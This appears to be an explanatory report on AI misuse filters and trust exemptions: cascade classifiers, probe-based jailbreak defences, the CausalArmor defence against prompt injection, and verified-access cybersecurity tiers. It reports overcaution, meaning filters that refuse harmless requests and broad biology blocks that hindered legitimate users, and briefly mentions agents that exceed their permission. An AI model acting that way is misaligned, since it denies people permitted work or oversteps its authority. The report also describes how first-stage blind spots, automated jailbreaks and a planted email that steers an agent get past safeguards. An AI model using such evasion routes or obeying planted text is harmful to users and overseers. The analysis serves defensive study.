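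Changes in the share of banned advertising suggest that enforcement effort mattered a great deal. A dedicated team helped cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Chinese revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to 16%. Reuters reports no change to the partner protection in that period. Meta had also briefly resumed verifying new agencies, so weaker vetting, as well as weaker enforcement, may have contributed to the rebound. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

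The two problems are hard to separate when an exemption rests on commercial value. Misconduct removes the reason for exempting a sender with a clean record, but an advertiser exempted for its high spending can still qualify after breaking the rules, and its spending on banned advertisements adds to its value. In 2024 Meta found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company higher prices and cut ties only later. Reuters visited the company's registered address and found that it did not exist.

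Higher prices deter fraudsters only if they remove most of the profit, and they earn Meta more from each banned advertisement that still runs. Rob Leathern, who formerly led Meta's business integrity work, suggested to Lazarus that platforms should measure each partner's violation rate and drop those that stay above a limit. This would make agencies answerable for the customers they accept. It would also settle whether violations are concentrated, because calculating a rate requires the total as well as the number of violations.

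Meta could also pause flagged advertisements until someone has reviewed them. Honest advertisers would lose some sales when the software flagged them by mistake. But Meta would no longer earn money from an advertisement while it waited for review, which would give the company a reason to hire more reviewers. Neither remedy would be enough if enforcement staff still had to ask the people responsible for advertising growth before closing an account.

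## Misuse filters that look closely only at suspicious requests

Meta's exemptions depended on who had posted or paid. The filters that AI developers use to block requests for help with weapons or hacking are mostly based on content instead. In a common design, called a cascade, a check that uses little compute scores every request, and a check that uses more compute examines only the suspicious ones. No user is exempt by default, although some developers filter less for users they have vetted.

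### Cost and recall

Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap first stage, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive second stage, and *f* the share of requests that the first stage escalates, or passes on to the second. Every request incurs *c*₁, and a share *f* also incurs *c*₂, so

average cost per request = *c*₁ + *f* *c*₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They assume that harmful requests make up a negligible share of real traffic, so they count only harmless ones in *f*, which makes *f* the first stage's false positive rate.

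Suppose the company that receives a million emails a day runs a filter on all of them for $240 a day, then has a strong model read the most suspicious 5% at one cent each. The total is $740 a day. Checking only mail from new senders costs $500 a day, so the company could give every email at least one check for another $240.

A cascade blocks a harmful request only if both stages catch it. If *r*₁ is the first stage's recall, and *r*₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful requests that reach it, then

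overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

If the first stage flags 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%, because the 5% that the first stage misses never reach it. The cascade's catch rate is given by the earlier formula *r*(1 − *a*), where *a* is now the share of harmful requests that the first stage lets through.

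As in Meta's cross-check, requiring every stage to agree produces few false alarms but more misses. A cascade can reduce the misses by setting the first stage's threshold low. The first stage may then raise many false alarms, but these don't annoy anyone because a flag only triggers a closer look. The lower threshold does increase *f*, because more requests get that closer look.

The value of *r*₂ also depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose each would catch 90% of harmful requests if it saw them all. If their mistakes are unrelated, the cascade catches 81%. If both stages miss exactly the same requests, it catches 90%, because the second stage would also have missed every request that the first one misses.

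Cunningham and colleagues sometimes found that a cascade was slightly more accurate than its stronger classifier alone on a fixed set of test requests. They think this is because the weak first stage removed many more of the stronger classifier's false alarms than its correct detections. They had not tested attackers who look for requests that the weak classifier labels safe, and they warned that the advantage might not hold against them.

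### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers look for conversations in which Claude might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and prohibited content. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

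That version judged requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a replacement that reads each answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. It was harder to get past but took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front, which cost about a third as much as the second stage. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the average cost is

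1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433 units, or 77%, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second stage on everything. The reported saving is larger, at 5.4 times less than the earlier single classifier, but most of it came from updating the second-stage classifier and making its software pipeline more efficient. Those changes alone cut compute to a third, which leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade. Rounding, or overheads that the formula omits, may explain why this is below 2.3.

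The first stage accounted for 77% of the total compute, so any large further reduction had to come from there. Halving the share of escalated traffic would have cut the total by only 12%.

### An almost free first stage

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

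probability of harm = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training the probe on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless.

The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations the model already computes to write its answer. For an open model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

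The probe must score an answer before it is complete, and one unusual token could set off a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average in operation. They also changed the training so that it does not penalise the probe for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

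The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system uses both. The probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. For these,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a filter scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would have ended in a refusal in live use.

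With a first stage that uses almost no compute, average compute falls from 0.433 units to about 0.055, which matches the reported eightfold reduction from the previous cascade. Multiplying that reduction by the earlier factor of 5.4 gives the roughly 40-fold reduction from the single classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the true false positive rate could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for comparison. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system's rate was only about a third lower.

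### What the attack tests found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 to look for a technique that would get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. After an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the red-teamers had found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at that level of detail.

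| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The rates fall steadily, but they are based on only 21 vulnerabilities. One more in the final system would have doubled its rate to about 0.010, above the rates of both the single classifier and the earlier cascade. If the final system were no better than the older design, red-teamers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. They would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming that attempts succeed independently.

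Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design. All three read requests and answers together, so that change probably helped. The effect of the cascade is harder to judge. The two-stage version had almost the same rate as the single classifier, so there is no sign of a large loss, but with only five vulnerabilities against two, a moderate loss could easily go undetected.

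The tests also used different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage version. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system's record did not last long either. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested three protected models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 25 harmful biology requests. One automated method evaded the deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%. The low rate in January therefore reflected the attacks the bounty hunters had tried, and a well-resourced attacker could do far better.

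### Adjusting the threshold after release

Developers can make a filter stricter when they learn of an attack, but harmless users then face more refusals. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company disabled both models for everyone and said it suspected that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was not currently possible.

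According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), access returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall against one known attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

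Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a "safety margin", which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The biology filter was very broad at first because, Anthropic explained, making it more precise would have delayed the model's release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

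### Google's two thresholds

Requests for help with a cyberattack can look much like ordinary security work, which makes them harder to filter. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built a cascade for this purpose in which the probe's score has two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the request.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system blocks the request.
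- If the score falls between them, a language model reads the request and decides.

The language model therefore handles only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. A high probe score leads to a second check in Anthropic's cascade, but a very high one in Google's leads straight to a refusal, so the false alarms with the highest scores are never reviewed.

Widening the gap between the thresholds raises both *f* and the cost. The best results with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage came from sending it about 8% of requests. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, that corresponds to sending Flash about 2% of requests, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures presumably describe different settings. The uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap.

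"Beating" Flash here means having a lower weighted error, which counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because real attacks are rare and false alarms affect many people. A cascade can therefore improve its score without catching more attacks. Miss rates for each kind of attack better indicate what might get past the first stage. In the table, the simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, and the improved probe uses the highest score from any short stretch of text.

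| Kind of attack | Missed by simple probe | Missed by improved probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe does reasonably well on short requests but misses nearly every attack in a very long input, because averaging over the whole input dilutes the harmful part. If it were the first stage of a cascade at that threshold, fewer than one in a hundred of those attacks would reach the second stage. The improved probe fixes this without training on long inputs, which would have taken 22 times the resources.

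The probe still misses 42.5% of the attacks from automated red-teaming, about twice as many as Flash. These rates apply to a probe used alone with a single threshold. A cascade would set its lower threshold below that one and send some of the missed attacks to Flash. Attacks that scored below the lower threshold would still get through, including many that Flash would have caught. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. Google has nevertheless deployed probes in Gemini, where they catch less sophisticated misuse with little compute.

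### Checking what steers an agent

An AI agent also needs protection from the text it retrieves, such as an email with planted instructions. A language model can clean every retrieved document before the agent acts on it, but this is slow and can remove useful information. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) cleans a document only when a test that takes little compute suggests that the document is steering the agent.

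The test runs when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a command. It estimates how much less likely the agent would be to choose that action if one part of the context were missing. For an action *Y*, a full context *C* and a part *X*,

influence of *X* = log P(*Y* given *C*) − log P(*Y* given *C* without *X*).

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and the agent proposes sending a file to a stranger. The probability of that action is 60% given the full context, 50% without the user's request, and 1% without one particular email. The request's influence is then log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and the email's is log(0.6/0.01), or about 4.1, so the email is clearly driving the action.

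CausalArmor divides these figures by the length of the agent's output so that long and short actions are comparable. It then flags any document whose influence exceeds that of the user's request minus a margin, τ. At τ = 0, it flags a document only if the document has more influence than the request. It cleans every document if τ is very large and none if τ is very negative. When a document is flagged, a language model removes planted instructions from it. CausalArmor also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the document, then asks the agent to choose its action again.

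To limit the test's overhead, a smaller model with 12 billion parameters estimates the probabilities for all versions of the context in one batch. *Causal Armor* (2026), the researchers' conference slides, puts the added delay at about 10% of the time a single call to the agent's main model takes.

Averaged over all the models and attacks tested, 0.29% of attacks succeeded. Without the step that deletes the agent's reasoning, the figure was 1.75%. In a harder test based on online shopping, the attacker could read the conversation and adjust the planted text. Attacks on an agent using Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor. CausalArmor lowered the agent's success rate on harmless tasks from 73.6% to 71.0% and increased the time taken by 38%. A conventional classifier let through 5.6% of attacks and added only 16% to the time, but cut success on harmless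 tasks to 55.1%.

In addition to using a cascade, CausalArmor exempts any action that is not on its privileged list from testing. Its examples of exempt actions are searching and reading. However, a web request can send data out as well as bring it in, so a company using CausalArmor could add web requests to the list.

The test also cannot show whether a document is honest. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice, a genuine invoice and a fraudulent one both supply the amount and the account number, so their influence would look much the same. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone. They also recommend keeping the smaller model's identity secret or changing the model from time to time, because an attacker who knew which model it was could practise attacks on it.

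### A second review that added little

A cascade is worthwhile only if its second stage adds something that a better threshold on the first would not. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. The test used Jev to protect a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 720 requests labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones that sounded risky.

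In the simplest set-up, Jev blocked every request with a harm score of 0.5 or more. In the selective version, it blocked requests that scored 0.9 or more and allowed those that scored below 0.3. For requests in between, the language model wrote an answer, which Jev then reviewed.

| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Requests with answer reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% | None |
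| One threshold, original | 2.4% | 10.8% | None |
| Selective review, original | 5.6% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| One threshold, 4% refusals | 4.6% | 4.0% | None |
| Selective review, 4% refusals | 3.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| One threshold, 10% refusals | 2.4% | 10.0% | None |
| Selective review, 10% refusals | 2.1% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

In the original settings, selective review refuses far fewer harmless requests, which seems a useful compromise, but raising the single threshold to 0.765 gives the same refusal rate with fewer harmful requests answered. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both policies to refuse 4% of harmless requests, selective review did better by 0.7 percentage points, or five requests out of 720. At a 10% refusal rate, the difference was two requests.

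Even these gains may come from tuning the thresholds on the same requests used to measure them. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the requests and tested them on the rest, both policies answered 2.8% of harmful requests and refused 14% of harmless ones. The best selective policy in that test did not review any answers.

The original policy's records help explain why. Jev reviewed 79 answers and blocked 13, of which seven were harmful and six were not. It answered 40 harmful requests, 29 after review and 11 without it, so a lower first threshold would have fixed only a minority of the misses.

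These numbers may understate how useful the review was, because the study counted any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer was safe. In a sample of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe. The second stage was also no stronger than the first, since Jev did both checks, and it reviewed each answer without seeing the request, which is the separation that Anthropic had abandoned. The study is good evidence against adding a second check by the same filter before tuning the first, but weaker evidence against escalating to a better filter.

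### When a cascade becomes an exemption

Unlike a rule that exempts known senders, a cascade checks every request at least once. Sending a harmless request does not exempt the sender from later checks, whereas on GitHub one accepted typo fix could. To avoid the second stage, an attacker has to make each harmful request look harmless to the first.

That protection disappears for any kind of request that the first stage cannot recognise. If an attacker finds a disguise that works reliably, *r*₁ might be 95% on the developer's test set but 5% against that attacker. With an *r*₂ of 90%, overall recall would fall from 85.5% to 4.5%, and a better second stage would hardly help. Most of the attacker's requests would skip the second stage, as if the developer had put them on a safe list. A blind spot in the first stage, such as the simple probe's with very long inputs, has the same effect without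 any effort from the attacker.

A fixed budget can also exempt harmful requests from the closer check. Suppose a developer lets the first stage escalate at most 5% of traffic, and harmless users begin asking more questions that look suspicious. To stay within the limit, the developer has to raise the threshold for escalation, so more harmful requests fall below it and skip the second stage. The developer still spends the same amount per request, but the system catches a smaller share of the harmful ones.

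The second stage's results would reveal these problems only if the developer also sent that stage a random sample of unescalated requests. In Anthropic's final system, sampling 0.5% of the requests the probe cleared would increase the compute used for filtering by about 9%. But if one in every 100,000 cleared requests were harmful, the sample would include one only about once in every 20 million cleared requests. For harm this rare, red-teamers could find a blind spot sooner by attacking the first stage on its own.

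## Reduced safeguards for verified cybersecurity users

Filters that judge a request by its content work badly when honest and dishonest users ask for the same thing, as they often do in cybersecurity. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask an AI model to find weaknesses in a program, one to repair them and the other to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic now refuse fewer such requests from people and organisations that have proved who they are.

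OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme as a pilot in February 2026 and later made it part of Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. Proof of identity does not establish that the verified person is the one using the account today, or that their requests are legitimate, so OpenAI has separate safeguards for each problem.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that a defender might send before repairing the code and an attacker might send about somebody else's. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people working in good faith. Six months later, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

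If two requests are identical, a filter that checks only their text must allow both or block both. Suppose a model receives 1,000 such requests, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers, and that answering one attacker does as much harm as answering 100 defenders does good. Refusing every request is then better than answering every request, because there are only 19 defenders for each attacker. Now suppose that 60% of the defenders' requests come from verified accounts, but only 2% of the attackers' do. If the model answers only verified accounts, it helps with 570 defenders' requests and one attacker's, so the good clearly outweighs the harm, although it still refuses the other 380 defenders' requests.

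The exemption stops being worthwhile once about 11% of the attackers' requests come from verified accounts. With a more capable model, answering one attacker might do 1,000 times as much harm as answering one defender does good, which would lower the limit to about 1%. Developers therefore have good reason to require stronger proof from users of more capable models.

### What each tier relaxes

OpenAI restricts cybersecurity requests in two ways. Filters outside the model screen them, and the model learns during training to refuse some of them itself. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue mainly relaxes the filters, while Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. By the end of November, OpenAI offered the following access:

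| Tier | Who can apply | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Earlier general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same models, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Organisations with Red access | GPT-6 Cyber as well |

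Approval for one model does not automatically extend to a more capable one. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, and even Red organisations need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because of concern that it could make attacks much more powerful if misused (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Requiring separate approval avoids the problem at PyTorch, where contributors who had corrected a typo got the same exemption no matter how valuable it had become.

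OpenAI compared the tiers on requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. The small gain from Blue suggests that nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals came from the model itself. But that gain is a poor measure of Blue's value, because Blue is meant for work such as analysing malware and checking reported vulnerabilities, for which OpenAI gave no completion rate.

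One sample request asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts browser cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, although the request didn't establish who owned the Mac. Refusals can do little to stop an attacker when a model answers 95% of such requests, so most of the protection has to come from controlling and monitoring access.

OpenAI prohibits all users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. Even under Red, it may block or slow a request, or send it to another model. After approval, an administrator must still enable reduced refusals for a user or project, and anyone using OpenAI's coding app must then switch them on. Routine work can therefore stay under the ordinary safeguards, but an attacker who takes over an enabled account can also switch on reduced refusals.

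### Checking who the person is

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and an assessment of signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The verification company Persona runs the process. For organisations, an administrator must submit the application. The organisation may also have to describe its security work and capabilities and name the workspace it expects to use.

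These checks make it harder for attackers to use anonymous accounts or return under a new name after a ban. They do much less to stop an attacker with genuine documents and no record of wrongdoing, just as a trusted-traveller scheme does little to stop terrorists who could pass its background check.

OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their holders to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not explain the error, say how many accounts were affected or say whether anyone had gained access improperly.

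### Checking who controls the account

Someone who steals a verified user's account also gains that user's trusted status. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a booming trade in hijacked AI accounts, but it covers AI accounts in general and is not evidence that criminals are selling verified ones.

From June, OpenAI required individual members who used its most permissive models to turn on the protections described in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). These replace passwords with passkeys (cryptographic credentials that prove a user's identity) or hardware security keys, shorten login sessions and disable account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI then announced that all individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, but later guidance gave existing members until 1 October.

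A hardware key stores the secret part of the passkey on a physical device, and nobody can copy it. A thief who tricks the owner into revealing a password therefore still cannot log in. OpenAI does not count a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager towards this requirement. Members who turn off the extra protection, or no longer have a qualifying key, can lose access and must verify their identity again. Support staff cannot bypass the protections, so an attacker cannot get in by persuading them to reset an account.

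Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the requirement will disrupt the resale of compromised accounts by making those accounts more expensive to exploit in bulk. Yubico sells the keys, but the argument is reasonable. Hardware keys protect less against malware on a computer where the owner is already logged in, and they do not stop an owner from logging in for somebody else.

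The requirement also has gaps when applied to organisations. They can instead attest that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method, which means OpenAI relies partly on their word. Their programs may also connect with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers to list the internet addresses their programs will use, so a copied key should not work from an attacker's own machine.

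### Checking whether the request is legitimate

A verified person using their own account can still ask for help with a crime. OpenAI allows members to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but a model usually cannot confirm that permission. OpenAI therefore restricts where members can use their access and monitors what they do with it.

Organisations using the API can enable reduced refusals only for specific projects, never for the default project. This keeps a security team's exemption from spreading to the rest of the company. If the exemption also covered a customer chatbot, any stranger who used it could benefit from the company's trusted status. In June, OpenAI told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. It now accepts a separate project inside an organisation that also serves customers, which is more convenient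 but depends on administrators setting it up correctly.

Members also may not resell their access, share it with outsiders or build it into products for customers. The ban addresses the problem Meta had with advertising agencies that rented out their protected accounts. But security firms work for clients, and a complete ban would stop them from using the models in much of that work. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets approved partners, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, use the models in their services. The partner keeps control of the model, and the client does not get direct access.

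Monitoring is the main defence against a dishonest member who has passed every earlier check. It requires OpenAI to see some of what members do, and the company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned of limits on permissive models under zero data retention, where OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. OpenAI can withdraw access when it finds abuse, but it cannot take back an exploit the model has already written. Where monitoring replaces an immediate refusal, the exemption has the same weakness as Meta's cross-check, which left harmful posts up until somebody reviewed them.

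An honest member's AI agent can also exceed its permission without being told to. OpenAI encourages members to use an automatic reviewer that can block risky actions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training protects third parties from an honest researcher's mistakes, but a dishonest researcher could define the scope to include a victim's systems.

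### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, which Anthropic introduced in October to replace a single level of access:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences, and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
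| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Verification relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the filters for biology still apply.

Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about the evidence it wants from organisations. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered as a business for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work. The one-year rule would delay an attacker who set up a company just to apply. Red Team organisations must also attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use.

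Limiting the number of users per organisation reduces the risk from insiders and stolen accounts. If each user independently has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing access or losing control of it, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 2.5% with 25 users, 7% with 75 and 63% with 1,000. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes back down. The limits do not cap the total number of users in the programme, which could still include many small teams.

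Anthropic is also phasing out API keys. Defense Access accepts keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. In the developer console, the two higher tiers already require administrators to turn keys off. A seven-day expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied key, but a week is long enough to request an exploit.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers. A security firm can apply to use Claude if its own staff review everything the customer receives. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model directly. It generally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations with an existing exemption can keep that exemption.

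### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dates the access to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for the selected organisations.

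The group reportedly used the model continuously but did not carry out cyberattacks with it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

These reports do not describe anyone posing as a verified customer or stealing a customer's account, so stricter ID checks and hardware keys for customers would probably not have kept the group out. The incident supports the objection that insiders and contractors can get around a vetted-access programme, but it is not evidence that verified defenders misuse their access. Background checks and limits on users might reduce the insider risk if they also cover the contractors who help run the service.

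### Who benefits and who is left out

The best argument for these programmes is that defenders need to find weaknesses before attackers do. An executive at SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose to publish this endorsement, so it may not be typical. OpenAI's own researchers used the model to find two flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system. These findings are stronger evidence that the model is useful, but they do not show how much outside defenders gain from verified access.

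In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) welcomes the head start for defenders but objects that it favours companies that can afford demanding compliance requirements. Those companies depend on open-source software whose maintainers often have no security budget. Independent maintainers can apply for Daybreak Blue or Anthropic's Defense Access, but they generally cannot get the most permissive tiers on their own.

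OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap with money and services. In February it committed $10 million in credits for defensive work, and by April it had offered free security scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects. After attacks on US water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. These offers let defenders benefit without running an offensive security team, but OpenAI still decides whom to help.

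Some legitimate defenders may be unable to get access. Daybreak is not available in every region, and Yubico reports that OpenAI was tightening access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about diversion are sensible, but an honest applicant cannot resolve them with better identity documents.

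In April, OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who could defend themselves. Its current criteria include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the process harder to game, but it also makes it harder for honest applicants to correct mistakes. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, with stronger evidence if they have it.

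### What the companies have published

OpenAI's completion rates measure how often its models answer advanced requests, not how many of those answers go to legitimate users. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many verified accounts it has suspended for misuse, or how often thieves take over verified accounts. They also do not appear to have published the share of legitimate security requests they refused before and after verification, which would directly measure the main benefit.

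Anthropic's broader figures cannot fill these gaps. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These show how attackers work, but not how common misuse is among verified members. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and reversed the ban in 1,700 cases, or roughly 3%. This percentage is not an error rate for bans, because many users may not appeal, and it does not cover people who failed verification.

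A useful comparison would give confirmed misuse per million cybersecurity requests for verified and unverified users. Even then, the company might find more misuse among verified users only because it watches them more closely, or less because attackers with trusted status are better at hiding what they do.

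## AI agents that decide which messages and sources to trust

OpenAI and Anthropic can ask a customer for identity documents before they relax a filter. An AI agent that reads email, web pages and messages from other agents can rarely do this, so it needs other grounds for trusting a sender. Some systems check the claims in a message, while others score each sender on past behavior.

### What a verified address leaves open

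Suppose the company's email agent receives a message from a long-standing supplier's address. The message gives a new bank account for future payments and asks the agent to send a competitor's latest invoices. It passes SPF and DKIM, which check the sender's domain, but a message from a hijacked account would pass too.

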